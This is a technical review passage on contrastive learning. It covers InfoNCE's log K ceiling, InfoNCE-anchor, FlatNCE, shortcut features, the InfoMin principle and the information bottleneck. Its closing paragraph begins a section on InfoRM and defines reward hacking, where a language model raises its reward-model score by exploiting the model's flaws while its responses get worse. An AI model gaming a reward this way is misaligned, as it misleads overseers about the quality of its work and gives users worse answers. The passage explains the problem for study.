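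JS_K and mutual information can also rank two representations differently. Suppose that one representation shares a fair coin toss with its partner, which is 1 bit of mutual information. Another shares a signal that is idle 90% of the time and otherwise contains one of about 40,600 equally likely messages, which is 2 bits. With K = 4 and the best critic, InfoNCE gives 0.78 bits for the coin and 0.32 for the signal. The coin still scores higher at K = 256, with 1.00 bits against 0.94, but the signal scores higher by K = 512. Most of the signal's information is in rare messages, each of which identifies the true partner with far more certainty than is needed to pick it from a few candidates, and the extra certainty doesn't raise the score. Training with small batches therefore favours common, coarse distinctions over rare, detailed ones.

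### The unknown factor and the anchor class

An obvious way to avoid the ceiling would be to train a critic with InfoNCE, treat e^f as the density ratio, and average its logarithm over true pairs. This fails because InfoNCE compares candidates only for the same y. If we multiply e^f by any positive function C(y), the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. The best critic therefore satisfies

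e^f(x,y) = C(y) · p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)),

and nothing in training determines C(y).

In the robot example, where the critic matches coin tosses to the room in which the robot finishes, the correct scores average 0.311 bits over true pairs. Adding 3 to both scores for the right-hand room doesn't change the answer to any InfoNCE question, because each question's candidates are coin tosses for a single room. But the robot finishes in that room a quarter of the time, so the plug-in estimate rises by 0.75 bits, to 1.06 bits, which is more than the coin's entropy.

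Ryu and colleagues remove this freedom by adding one more answer, "none of these". In some questions, which they call the anchor class, every candidate is a negative. Writing r for e^f, the critic's probabilities become

P(none) = ν / (ν + Σ_j r_j) and P(candidate j) = r_j / (ν + Σ_j r_j),

where ν sets how common the anchor questions are, at a fraction ν/(K + ν) of the total. Suppose ν = 1 and three candidates have density ratios of 8, 0.5 and 0.5. The probability of "none" is 1/10. If the critic doubled all three ratios, it would fall to 1/19, and the critic would too often miss that the true partner was absent. In ordinary InfoNCE, doubling the ratios changes nothing, since 8/9 equals 16/18. With the anchor, the best critic is exactly the density ratio.

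The resulting method, InfoNCE-anchor, has no log K ceiling because it uses the multiple-choice question only for training. Its estimate is the average of log r over true pairs. Like the estimate from f-DIME, another plug-in method, this average is not guaranteed to stay below the true value. Setting ν = 0 gives InfoNCE, and setting K = 1 and ν = 1 gives an ordinary classifier that separates true pairs from shuffled ones.

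Ryu and colleagues tested the estimator on Gaussian data, handwritten digit images and language-model features of film reviews. The true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 bits, and the batches had 64 pairs, so InfoNCE could not exceed 6 bits. InfoNCE-anchor followed the true values most closely on all three kinds of data, with low variance over 20 runs. The version with K = 1 did about as well on the Gaussians but worse on images and text, which suggests that many candidates help the critic learn the ratio.

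They also used the learned ratios to predict which proteins interact, classifying a pair as interacting if its log density ratio exceeded a threshold. The inputs were features from a pretrained protein language model. They measured the probability that an interacting pair scores higher than a non-interacting one, averaged over 20 runs. InfoNCE-anchor reached 0.80 for kinases (enzymes that modify other proteins) and their targets, and 0.97 for ligands and receptors, compared with 0.77 and 0.95 for the K = 1 version. The gap for kinases is well within the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08. They could not use ordinary InfoNCE because the unknown C(y) makes scores for different proteins incomparable.

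The anchor did not help representation learning. Ryu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then fitted a linear classifier to its features:

| Training objective | Accuracy of linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.98 |
| InfoNCE-anchor | 65.74 |
| χ² | 65.59 |
| InfoNCE-anchor with K = 1 | 61.69 |
| Spherical | 4.33 |

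They infer that C(y) is either nearly constant in practice or irrelevant to the features. The spherical objective is InfoNCE-anchor with a different scoring rule. In theory it has the same optimal critic, so its collapse is probably an optimisation failure.

The χ² objective compares true and shuffled pairs directly and does not depend on K, yet it came within 0.4 points of InfoNCE. This counts against Ryu and colleagues' further conclusion, based on the weak K = 1 result, that a large K is important for good features.

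### FlatNCE and what larger batches buy

In *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), Chen, Gan and colleagues tried to fix the training problem without enlarging the batch. They attributed it to the weak gradient near the ceiling and the rounding errors that corrupt that gradient. Software usually computes the loss by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and in single precision, adding 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1.

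Their objective, FlatNCE, removes the true pair from the denominator. For each y, it sums e^(f(negative) − f(true)) over the negatives and divides the sum by a copy of itself that the software treats as a constant. The value is always 1, which explains the name, but the gradient is not zero. The gradient is −1 for the true score and totals +1 across the negatives, divided among them in proportion to e^f. In the example with four candidates, the negatives receive 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

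These are the InfoNCE gradients divided by 1 − P. For a single question, FlatNCE therefore changes the scores in the same direction as InfoNCE, but its gradients do not shrink as P approaches 1. It also gives more weight than InfoNCE does to questions the critic already answers well. FlatNCE's value never changes, so it gives no estimate of mutual information. To track progress, Chen and colleagues ran InfoNCE on the trained features with a very large pool of negatives. By this measure, the FlatNCE features kept gaining information after SimCLR's had levelled off.

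On CIFAR-10, FlatNCE with a batch of 16 matched the accuracy of SimCLR with a batch of 128. The advantage was smaller for features trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and transferred to six other datasets. FlatNCE beat SimCLR on all six, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Larger batches still improved both methods, so their benefit isn't limited to countering the vanishing gradient.

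Doubling the batch raises InfoNCE's ceiling by only 1 bit. Results from Beitollahi and colleagues help separate this effect from the other benefits of a larger batch. They trained a ResNet-50, a larger image network, on ImageNet with either InfoNCE or a feature-wise objective, which applies the same multiple-choice question to features instead of images. The critic is given one feature's values across the batch and must pick the same feature, computed from the other views, out of 8,192 candidates. The number of candidates stays the same as the batch grows. The table gives accuracy for a linear classifier and for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images.

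| Batch size | InfoNCE ceiling (nats) | Linear, InfoNCE (%) | Linear, feature-wise (%) | Nearest-neighbour, InfoNCE (%) | Nearest-neighbour, feature-wise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.16 | 60.4 | 63.8 | 37.2 | 46.4 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 45.5 | 50.1 |

InfoNCE gained about twice as much from the larger batches as the feature-wise objective did, as expected if the number of candidates matters. But the feature-wise objective also improved. A larger batch gives it more images on which to compare features, and averages out gradient noise for any objective. Chen and colleagues add that larger batches allow a higher learning rate, which shortens training.

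### A loose bound, a biased estimate and poor features

Criticism of InfoNCE often combines three complaints with different causes and remedies. A bound is loose if it stays below the mutual information even with the best critic and unlimited data. A sample estimate is biased if its average over many batches differs from the quantity it should estimate. The table, which assumes that the critic was trained on separate data, shows that a tight bound can still have a biased sample estimate.

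| Bound | Equals mutual information with the best critic? | Is the sample average an unbiased estimate of the bound? |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | No, it is lower at every finite K | Yes |
| DV | Yes | No |
| NWJ | Yes | Yes, but with high variance |

InfoNCE is a biased estimator of mutual information only because it is a loose lower bound. Averaging over more batches of the same size does not help, since the average converges to the value of the bound rather than to the mutual information. Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, describe InfoNCE as giving up tightness for lower variance. A larger batch size K makes the bound tighter, but no guaranteed lower bound can be much larger than the logarithm of the sample size. InfoNCE-anchor reduces the bias by giving up the guarantee that the estimate is a lower bound.

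Neither complaint implies that the features are poor. The anchor greatly improved the estimates and left the features slightly worse. Beitollahi and colleagues also found that the InfoNCE score is a bad guide to the quality of features. They measured it on held-out images in batches of 256, for networks trained with InfoNCE, with the feature-wise objective, and with an equal mixture of the two:

| Training objective | InfoNCE score (nats, maximum 5.55) | Linear accuracy (%) | Nearest-neighbour accuracy (%) |
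|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.21 | 64.2 | 45.5 |
| Feature-wise | 4.52 | 65.8 | 50.1 |
| Mixture | 5.22 | 67.2 | 50.7 |

The feature-wise network had the lowest score but beat the InfoNCE network on both tests. The mixture scored almost the same as the InfoNCE network but was 3 points more accurate with a linear classifier. This may be because the feature-wise objective discourages duplicate features, and the InfoNCE score does not directly measure duplication. But two of the scores are close to the ceiling, where large differences in the true mutual information could be hidden, so these results are evidence about the InfoNCE score and not about mutual information itself.

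The temperature τ also limits the value InfoNCE can reach. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so at τ = 1 two scores can differ by at most 2, and InfoNCE cannot exceed 2 nats at any batch size. At τ = 0.01 this limit is 200 nats, so log K is the only limit that matters. Yet in the same ImageNet experiments, InfoNCE features reached a linear accuracy of 56.2% at τ = 1 and only 48.3% at τ = 0.01. The best result, 64.2%, was at τ = 0.1. Temperature also determines how strongly training concentrates on the most similar negatives, and this effect probably matters more here than the limit on InfoNCE.

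Recovering more information can even reduce accuracy. *InfoNCE* (Rusak, 2025) describes AnInfoNCE, a variant of the InfoNCE loss that allows some properties of an image to vary more than others between its two views. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the previously collapsed information, but its features did worse on downstream tasks.

Chen and colleagues have the main evidence for a link between mutual information and accuracy. Across checkpoints from their CIFAR-10 training runs, accuracy correlated at 0.65 with mutual information when they estimated it with a very large pool of negatives. The correlation was not evident when they used the usual single-batch estimate, so the log K ceiling may have hidden a real connection in some earlier comparisons. But both accuracy and mutual information tend to rise as a network trains, so a correlation across checkpoints does not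 show that raising mutual information improves the features.

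## Why more information can give worse representations

In 2019 Tschannen and colleagues tested the link between mutual information and accuracy more directly, using encoders whose mutual information could not change. The features still got better or worse. Their experiments, like most contrastive learning, align two views of the same thing.

### Two views and a matching pair

A view is a partial or altered version of an item, such as half of a photograph or a random crop of it, or a record of the item in another medium. In CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, one view is an image and the other is its caption. One encoder, g₁, receives only the view X₁, and another, g₂, receives only X₂, though both may be the same network. As in SimCLR, two views of the same item form a matching pair, and the rest of the batch supplies the negatives. The usual objective for two media, given in *The "Law"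 of the Unconscious Contrastive Learner* (Che and Eysenbach, 2025), applies InfoNCE in both directions, so the critic must pick each image's caption from all the captions in the batch and each caption's image from all the images.

Training raises an estimate of the mutual information between the two sets of features. By the data processing inequality,

I(g₁(X₁); g₂(X₂)) ≤ I(X₁; X₂).

The encoders can therefore maximize the objective by keeping everything the views share, and keeping a detail that appears in only one view does not increase it. The designer decides what the views share by choosing how to make them.

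If the two views are identical, the objective gives almost no guidance. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* that a close relative of InfoNCE then has the same value however the features are reassigned among the images, so it does not favour placing two dogs nearer to each other than to a lorry. Random alterations help when two different images can produce the same view, as close crops of two dogs' fur might. In tests on ImageNet, cropping accounted for most of the benefit of basic alterations. Flipping and conversion to grey, which rarely make different images produce the same view, did about as well as no alteration.

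### Experiments with half digits

Tschannen and colleagues used the top and bottom halves of MNIST digits as the two views. After training the encoders without labels, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of the top half and measured how often it identified the digit. A linear classifier fitted to the raw pixels of the top half reached about 85% accuracy, and ordinary networks trained with labels reached about 94%.

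One experiment used encoders that are invertible by design, so the input can always be recovered from the features. Whatever the weights, the mutual information between the features of an image's two halves equals that between the halves themselves, so maximizing its exact value would give no gradient. Yet training raised both the InfoNCE and the NWJ estimates, and linear classification accuracy rose above the pixel baseline. The gain came entirely from how the estimates differ from the true mutual information. A simple critic probably gives a higher estimate when the features have a simple form, which also suits a linear classifier.

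Next they trained an encoder of the same invertible type to push a linear classifier's output towards equal probabilities for all ten digits. A new classifier trained on the resulting features did worse than one trained on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. The earlier thought experiment with PNG files illustrates the same point without any training.

Tschannen and colleagues also tried encoders that could discard information. They added the same faint random noise to both halves, which made the noise part of the shared information, and started the encoders close to a plain copy of the input, which maximises mutual information. Training moved the encoders away from copying and made them steadily harder to invert. They seemed to suppress the noise, yet the estimates of mutual information and the accuracy both rose. An encoder that is hard to invert numerically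 may still preserve everything in principle, so this experiment does not prove that the true mutual information fell.

The choice of critic also mattered. A bilinear critic, which computes a weighted sum of products of feature pairs, gave the loosest NWJ bound and the most accurate features. A small neural network that took both sets of features together gave the tightest bound, but its features were barely more accurate than the pixels. A powerful critic can probably decode the shared information from almost any arrangement, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to arrange it simply.

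Finally, they trained different encoders to the same mutual-information estimate, either 2 or 4 nats. Convolutional encoders, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, clearly outperformed fully connected ones. Both types had reached the same 94% accuracy when trained with labels, so the difference came from what each learned from the contrastive objective.

These experiments used small images, and the conclusion that some encodings are bad depends on using a linear classifier. A more powerful classifier could undo many of them, but if it needs many labels to do so, it could have learned from the pixels instead, and the representation was meant to save labels. The result for invertible encoders also does not depend on image size, because invertible maps preserve mutual information.

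*Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) extends the argument to continuous features. If the features of an image and its caption match exactly, their mutual information is infinite whether the features spread over a two-dimensional surface or only along a curve, so maximising mutual information cannot explain why InfoNCE learns features that spread over the surface.

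### InfoMin and the choice of views

The encoders maximise the information that the views share, so a designer may get better features by making the views share less. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, call this the InfoMin principle. Let Y be the label that a later task must predict from the item X. The ideal views satisfy

I(X₁;X₂) = I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y) = I(X;Y).

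Under the InfoMin principle, the best views for contrastive learning share all the information relevant to the label and nothing else. If they share less, the features lack information that the task needs. If they share more, the features also contain irrelevant detail, which can make a classifier generalise worse. The proof that such views are optimal assumes encoders that keep exactly what the views share. InfoMin leaves the encoders' objective unchanged and changes the views it is applied to.

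Tian and colleagues tested this idea by cutting pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from large photographs, with offsets between the patches of 64 to 384 pixels in each direction. As the offset grew, the InfoNCE estimate fell, while accuracy on two sets of small photographs rose until the offset reached 128 pixels and then fell. Accuracy peaked in a similar way when they varied the strength of random colour changes and the smallest permitted crop, which worked best at 20% of the image. When they split images into colour channels instead, accuracy rose as the estimate fell, without a later decline.

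Training with a combination of stronger alterations reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR on the same type of network. Several parts of the training differed between the two, so the result is better evidence that the recipe works than that the explanation for it is correct.

Without labels, however, nothing indicates which side of the peak a pair of views is on. Tian and colleagues trained a network to recolour images so that one channel shared as little information as possible with the other two. With ordinary red, green and blue channels, recolouring raised average accuracy from 81.5% to 82.4%, but results varied widely between runs. When they also used 5,000 labels to keep the class recognisable in both views, accuracy rose to 86.0%. With channels that already separate brightness from colour, recolouring without labels lowered accuracy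 from 86.6% to 84.3%.

### Shortcut features

Irrelevant detail shared by two views can do more harm than added noise. Tian and colleagues placed moving digits on photographic backgrounds and controlled which properties the two views had in common. They tested how well each property could be predicted from the features. Random guessing among the ten classes gives an error of 90%.

| What the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Error in the digit's position (pixels) |
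|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

When two views show the same digit, giving them the same background as well increases the information they share, but it raised the error on the digit from 16.8% to 88.2%. The background is a shortcut feature, an easy cue that is enough to match a view to its true partner. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) calls a feature such as the digit suppressed if the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever value that feature takes.

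Much of this failure comes from the estimator. If digit and background are independent, a representation that recorded both would have up to 3.3 bits more mutual information than one that recorded only the background. But the InfoNCE estimate barely increases with those extra bits once the background is enough to identify the partner within the batch. The objective is also at fault, because when an encoder has room for only one bit, even exact mutual information would be the same whether that bit described the digit or the background.

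In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) made the competition between features explicit by attaching a random number to each image as extra channels, identical in both views. With sixteen random bits, an image in a set of 256 has a 99.6% chance of having a unique number. Across this and two other datasets, they found that a few bits of an easy shared feature could reduce or completely prevent the learning of other features. However, objects in the same picture do not always compete. SimCLR learned to recognise single digits with about 99% accuracy from canvases that held eight digits of equal size, but when one digit was larger, it suppressed learning of the smaller one.

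Designers usually remove shortcuts one at a time. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that SimCLR needed random colour changes because the network could otherwise match views by their colour profile alone. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) lists other shortcuts found in related methods. These include colour fringes from the lens, which converting images to grey removes, and the movement of a film camera, which stabilisation removes. The list includes no remedy for a dominant object.

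Models can also learn shortcuts from captions. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that CLIP gives overlapping features to captions that mention an object and captions that deny its presence, possibly because it treats a caption as an unordered bag of words. A batch rarely contains both a caption and its negation, so ignoring the word "not" probably raises the training loss very little.

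### When several reports match one scan

Sometimes the definition of a matching pair encourages a model to use shortcuts. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP-style encoders on chest X-rays and their reports. With batches of 128, the model's ability to recognise findings from short text prompts rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. During the decline, its accuracy at locating an enlarged heart fell from 0.394 to 0.213, and its attention shifted from the heart to markers and medical devices.

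Gao and colleagues trace this to reports that are true of many patients. "No pleural effusion" describes every X-ray without fluid around the lungs, but InfoNCE counts only the report paired with that X-ray as correct. If m reports in a batch are true of an image, an encoder that represents only clinical facts must score them equally, so the paired report gets a probability of at most 1/m and the loss cannot fall below log m. With eight such reports, the minimum is 2.08 nats. The encoder can reduce the loss further only by learning cues that identify the individual pair, such as a phrase in the report or a mark at the edge of the image.

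Larger batches make the problem worse. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the gradient splits into one part that favours every true report and another that singles out the paired one. The ratio of their squared lengths is

(identity part) / (clinical part) = B(m − 1) / (B − m),

where B is the batch size. If one report in eight is true of a given image, the ratio is 17 for a batch of 128 and 145 for a batch of 1,024. In the experiments, training with batches of 1,024 failed to learn at all.

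Gao and colleagues reproduced both failures with synthetic pictures of coloured blocks, whose descriptions overlap in the same way but which have none of the peculiarities of medical data. A classifier trained on labelled X-rays did not decline, which they take as evidence against ordinary overfitting. This does not rule out memorisation of individual pairs, which their theory predicts, because training on labels does not reward memorising pairs. Their remedy is to treat a report as a match whenever its clinical statements agree with the image. This largely removed the decline, and training remained stable with batches of 2,048. The remedy corrected what the features should be informative about and left the estimator almost unchanged.

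### The Wasserstein dependency measure

Ozair and colleagues tried to discourage shortcuts by changing the measure of dependence. Because mutual information ignores the size of a difference, an encoder can exaggerate one small difference and neglect the rest. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it travels. The Wasserstein dependency measure applies it to true and shuffled pairs:

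I_W(X;Y) = W(p(x,y), p(x)p(y)).

For example, a robot stands d metres to the left or right of a doorway with equal probability, and X and Y are two exact records of its position. The mutual information is 1 bit for any d above zero. Turning the true pairs into independent ones means moving half the probability a distance of 2d, so the Wasserstein dependency measure is d. The measure is 5 at a distance of five metres and 0.001 at a millimetre.

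The measure also has a form that a critic can optimise:

I_W(X;Y) = max over f of E[f(x,y)] − E′[f(x,y)],

where E averages over true pairs and E′ over shuffled ones. The critic f must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its score cannot change by more than the distance between two inputs. A small difference can then earn only a small reward, and the encoder has to represent more of the differences between samples to raise the score.

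Ozair and colleagues kept the InfoNCE formula and added a penalty that approximately enforces the Lipschitz limit. They compared this with contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which uses InfoNCE without the limit. One test paired an image of several handwritten characters, each from a different alphabet, with an image of the next character in each alphabet. With 50,000 training pairs, CPC learned almost perfectly when images had one or two characters, which allow 55 and 2,860 combinations. Its performance fell sharply at three characters, which allow 137,280 combinations. The constrained version declined more gradually and did better throughout.

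It was also less sensitive to batch size and reached its best result with batches of only 32 pairs. On left and right halves of celebrity faces, it scored 0.87 at predicting facial attributes with both fully connected and convolutional encoders. CPC scored 0.85 with fully connected encoders and 0.82 with convolutional ones.

The advantage on faces is small, and the experiments did not train on the actual Wasserstein measure. Restricting the critic may itself have helped, as it did in the experiments with half digits. The method also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because it requires choosing a suitable distance. Ozair and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which can give more weight to changes in a large, unimportant background than to changes in a small, important object. They also warn that their penalty may work poorly on complex tasks. METRA later applied the idea to skill discovery,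 using a Wasserstein measure with a distance based on time.

### The dispute over why contrastive learning works

Tschannen and colleagues proposed metric learning as a better explanation than mutual information. Metric learning trains an encoder to place similar items closer together than dissimilar ones. If both views use the same encoder and the critic is the inner product of their features, InfoNCE is the same as an existing metric-learning loss, apart from a constant and the sign. This explains why simple critics succeed, since an inner product is a sensible measure of closeness even though it gives a weaker bound on mutual information than necessary.

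It also explains why negatives matter. InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information only if the negatives are drawn independently, and Tschannen and colleagues showed that dependent negatives can push the estimate above the true value. Yet in work on speech, negatives from the same speaker produced better features than negatives from a mixture of speakers. Wu and colleagues partly addressed this with a mutual-information bound that remains valid when the negatives are drawn from the harder candidates. Using it improved results on several tasks, but the new bound is never higher than InfoNCE, so a tighter estimate cannot explain the improvement.

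Ryu and colleagues found that their InfoNCE-anchor improved the estimates of mutual information without improving the features, and they attribute useful features to learning "structured density ratios" instead. Each pair of items has its own density ratio, whereas mutual information is a single average of the log ratios. The structure comes from requiring an inner product of two feature vectors to reproduce the ratio, which tends to give similar vectors to items with similar partners. Che and Eysenbach prove that if one pair of encoders aligns images with text and another aligns text with sound, the inner product of image and sound features can rank how well they match, even though training never paired them. Mutual information alone would not give this result. The proof assumes that text accounts for all the dependence between image and sound, that training has learned the ratios correctly,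 and that the features spread evenly over a sphere.

Cheng and colleagues explain the features as clusters created by the random alterations. Let Aᵢ be the probability that a randomly chosen source image produces view i. In a simplified contrastive loss, training pulls views i and j together when

E[AᵢAⱼ] − E[Aᵢ]E[Aⱼ] > 0,

which means that they tend to come from the same sources. The density ratio for the two views is E[AᵢAⱼ] divided by E[Aᵢ]E[Aⱼ], so this condition holds exactly when the ratio is above 1. Clustering and density ratios are therefore two descriptions of the same target, and metric learning describes the geometry that results. All three concern how the features are arranged, which mutual information ignores.

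*Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (Sabby, Sui and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed recent defence of the information view. It starts from the DV bound, which penalises high scores for shuffled pairs, and uses it to explain methods that don't use shuffled pairs. One of these, SimSiam, holds one branch fixed and trains the other to match it, using a small extra network called a predictor. Sabby and colleagues interpret holding one branch fixed as a way of increasing the bound one encoder at a time, and the predictor as a substitute for the missing penalty.

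Their ablations fit this account. When they removed the penalty from their own minimal method, the features collapsed, meaning the encoder gave nearly the same output for every image. Adding a predictor prevented this. SimSiam also collapsed without its predictor, but restoring the penalty instead brought its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 88.4%, close to the original 89.7%.

But collapse is a weak test of mutual information, because constant features score zero on every other sensible measure of dependence too. In Ryu and colleagues' comparison, the χ² objective, which bounds a different divergence, did almost as well as InfoNCE. Sabby and colleagues report that mutual-information estimates rose during training for all eight methods they tested. Their critic was a plain cosine similarity, which limits the DV estimate to 2 nats, so the estimates are only a rough guide to the true values.

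Researchers still use the information view to design methods in work from 2026. Beitollahi and colleagues relate their sample-wise and feature-wise objectives to the mutual information between whole matrices of features, which helps explain why the two objectives complement each other. *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) builds on a lemma that equates minimising InfoNCE with maximising mutual information. With finite batches, InfoNCE and mutual information can rank representations differently, as in the earlier example of the coin and the mostly idle signal, so the lemma is safer to use as a source of ideas than as an explanation of what training does.

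Sabby and colleagues conclude that maximising mutual information is necessary to prevent collapse but not sufficient for good features. Among the methods that alternate between branches, their minimal version had the highest estimated mutual information by all three of their estimators. Yet it was less accurate than BYOL, an established method of the same family, scoring 88.6% against 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 70.8% against 81.1% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, although it trained with smaller batches on the latter. It is also doubtful that reaching the maximum is necessary, since an encoder can avoid collapse with far less, and InfoMin's best views are designed to lower the maximum itself.

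## Information bottlenecks: what compression discards and keeps

InfoMin keeps irrelevant detail out of a representation through the choice of views. The information bottleneck instead penalises detail in the objective itself.

### The objective and its variational form

Let X be the input, Y the target, and T the representation that an encoder computes from X alone. The bottleneck objective, which training maximises, is

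I(Y;T) − β I(X;T),

where β is the price of each bit that T holds about the input. Without the second term, an encoder that copied its input would always be optimal.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replace both terms with bounds that a designer can compute. They bound the information about the target from below, using the Barber–Agakov bound:

I(Y;T) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)],

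where q is a decoder, a network that predicts the target from the representation. They bound the information about the input from above:

I(X;T) ≤ E[KL(p(t|x)‖r(t))],

where p(t|x) is the encoder's output distribution and r(t) is a fixed distribution, here a standard Gaussian, that replaces the unknown overall distribution of T. The two bounds together give a lower bound on the whole objective. If the designer used a lower bound for the penalised term as well, training could reduce the penalty by loosening that bound instead of discarding information.

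Training cannot change H(Y), so the loss to minimise is

L = E[−log q(y|t)] + β E[KL(p(t|x)‖r(t))].

The first part is the usual classification loss. For the second part, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each feature, and draws the feature at random from that Gaussian. Each feature adds ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats to this part. A feature with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every input is pure noise and adds nothing, while one with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats.

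On MNIST digits, Alemi and colleagues reduced test error from 1.38% to 1.13% with β = 0.001. Above about β = 0.01, error rose sharply because T no longer held the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. Error was lowest when the upper bound on I(X;T) was between 10 and 100 bits, so these networks may have kept much more information than the label required.

### Three problems when the input determines the label

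*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) identifies three problems that arise whenever Y is a deterministic function of X, as it is in most classification datasets. Even an ambiguous image has a single label if the training set contains each image only once.

The problems follow from the shape of the information bottleneck curve, which shows the largest possible I(Y;T) for each value of I(X;T). I(Y;T) cannot exceed H(Y) or, by the data processing inequality, I(X;T). When X determines Y, the curve follows the lower of these limits. It rises in a straight line, with I(Y;T) equal to I(X;T), until both equal H(Y), and then stays flat.

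One problem is that the rising part of the curve contains trivial solutions. Suppose that T reveals Y with probability a and is otherwise blank. A blank leaves the full uncertainty H(Y), so

I(Y;T) = H(Y) − (1 − a)H(Y) = aH(Y).

Since T depends on X only through Y, I(X;T) is also aH(Y), so every value of a gives a point on the optimal curve. With ten equally likely digits, a = 0.3 gives about 1 bit for both quantities. A representation that records whether the digit is odd or even has 1 bit for both, so it scores practically the same, even though it groups the digits by a shared property while the other sometimes gives the answer and sometimes gives nothing. Similarly, nothing in the objective encourages a compressed representation of ImageNet to merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots, though a designer might hope it would.

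Another problem is that changing β does not move the solution along the curve. For any β between 0 and 1,

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T) ≤ (1 − β) I(Y;T) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y).

The first step uses I(X;T) ≥ I(Y;T), and the second uses I(Y;T) ≤ H(Y). A representation that copies only the label reaches the upper limit. Any other solution that reaches it must satisfy both inequalities with equality, so it lies at the same corner, where the rising and flat parts of the curve meet. For the digits, copying the label scores 1.66 bits at β = 0.5, while the odd–even representation scores 0.5. Copying the label also scores higher at β = 0.9, with 0.33 bits against 0.1. All points on the rising part tie at β = 1, and all points on the flat part tie at β = 0.

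Kolchinsky and colleagues solve this problem by squaring the penalty:

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)².

The squared objective penalizes each additional bit of I(X;T) more than the last. On the rising part of the curve, the best solution sets I(X;T) to the smaller of 1/(2β) and H(Y), so β controls the amount of compression. In tests on MNIST, the original objective produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed one, one with a tight cluster for each digit, and one in which all the digits collapsed together. The squared objective produced solutions with ten, six, three and one clusters as β increased, but the groupings were arbitrary and varied between runs. One three-cluster solution gave the 1s and the 7s a cluster each and put the other eight digits in the third.

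The third problem arises in networks with several layers that make no errors on their training data. The last layer of such a network must contain all the information about the training labels, and by the data processing inequality, so must every earlier layer. The layers can then differ only in how much other information they keep. This rules out, for these networks, the tradeoff that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017, in which later layers sacrifice some information about the label for greater compression.

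A better estimator would not fix these faults, because they come from the objective itself, and they persist approximately when X almost determines Y. They are not always harmful, since a designer who wants T to contain only the label can use almost any β. The encoder in the MNIST tests also adds Gaussian noise to its features, so it cannot represent the solution that randomly leaves T blank. As in contrastive learning, the form of the encoder rules out some bad solutions that the objective allows.

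### How "compression" came to depend on the estimator

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also suggested that ordinary training compresses the input without an explicit penalty. Their proposal led researchers to track I(X;T) during training, and the results depended heavily on how they estimated it.

In a deterministic network with continuous features, different inputs usually produce different features. On a finite dataset, I(X;T) then stays at its maximum throughout training. Early studies avoided this by rounding the features into bins. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a feature the values 0.12, 0.18, 0.83 and 0.87. Bins of width 0.1 group the inputs into two pairs and give an estimate of 1 bit, while bins of width 0.01 separate all four and give the true value of 2 bits.

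Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018 that the apparent compression came from combining bins with activation functions such as tanh, which flatten out at both ends. As weights grow, more activations move towards the extremes and fall into the same bins. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this work, reports that many deep layers showed no compression when the bins were small. By contrast, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ReLU networks, whose activations have no upper limit, showed more compression when the bins adapted to the range of the activations than when they did not.

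In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld and colleagues explained much of the disagreement by showing that binned estimates measure how tightly the features cluster. They then added noise to the features, which makes I(X;T) meaningful, and found that I(X;T) did fall during training as the features of inputs from the same class moved closer together.

The link between compression and generalisation is weaker. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a linear network that Saxe and colleagues built to show generalisation without compression. The 2020 review describes a tanh network that compressed but badly overfitted.

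### Reward hacking and InfoRM

Developers often align language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model on pairs of responses in which annotators have marked the better one, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the language model gets higher scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model while the quality of its responses falls.

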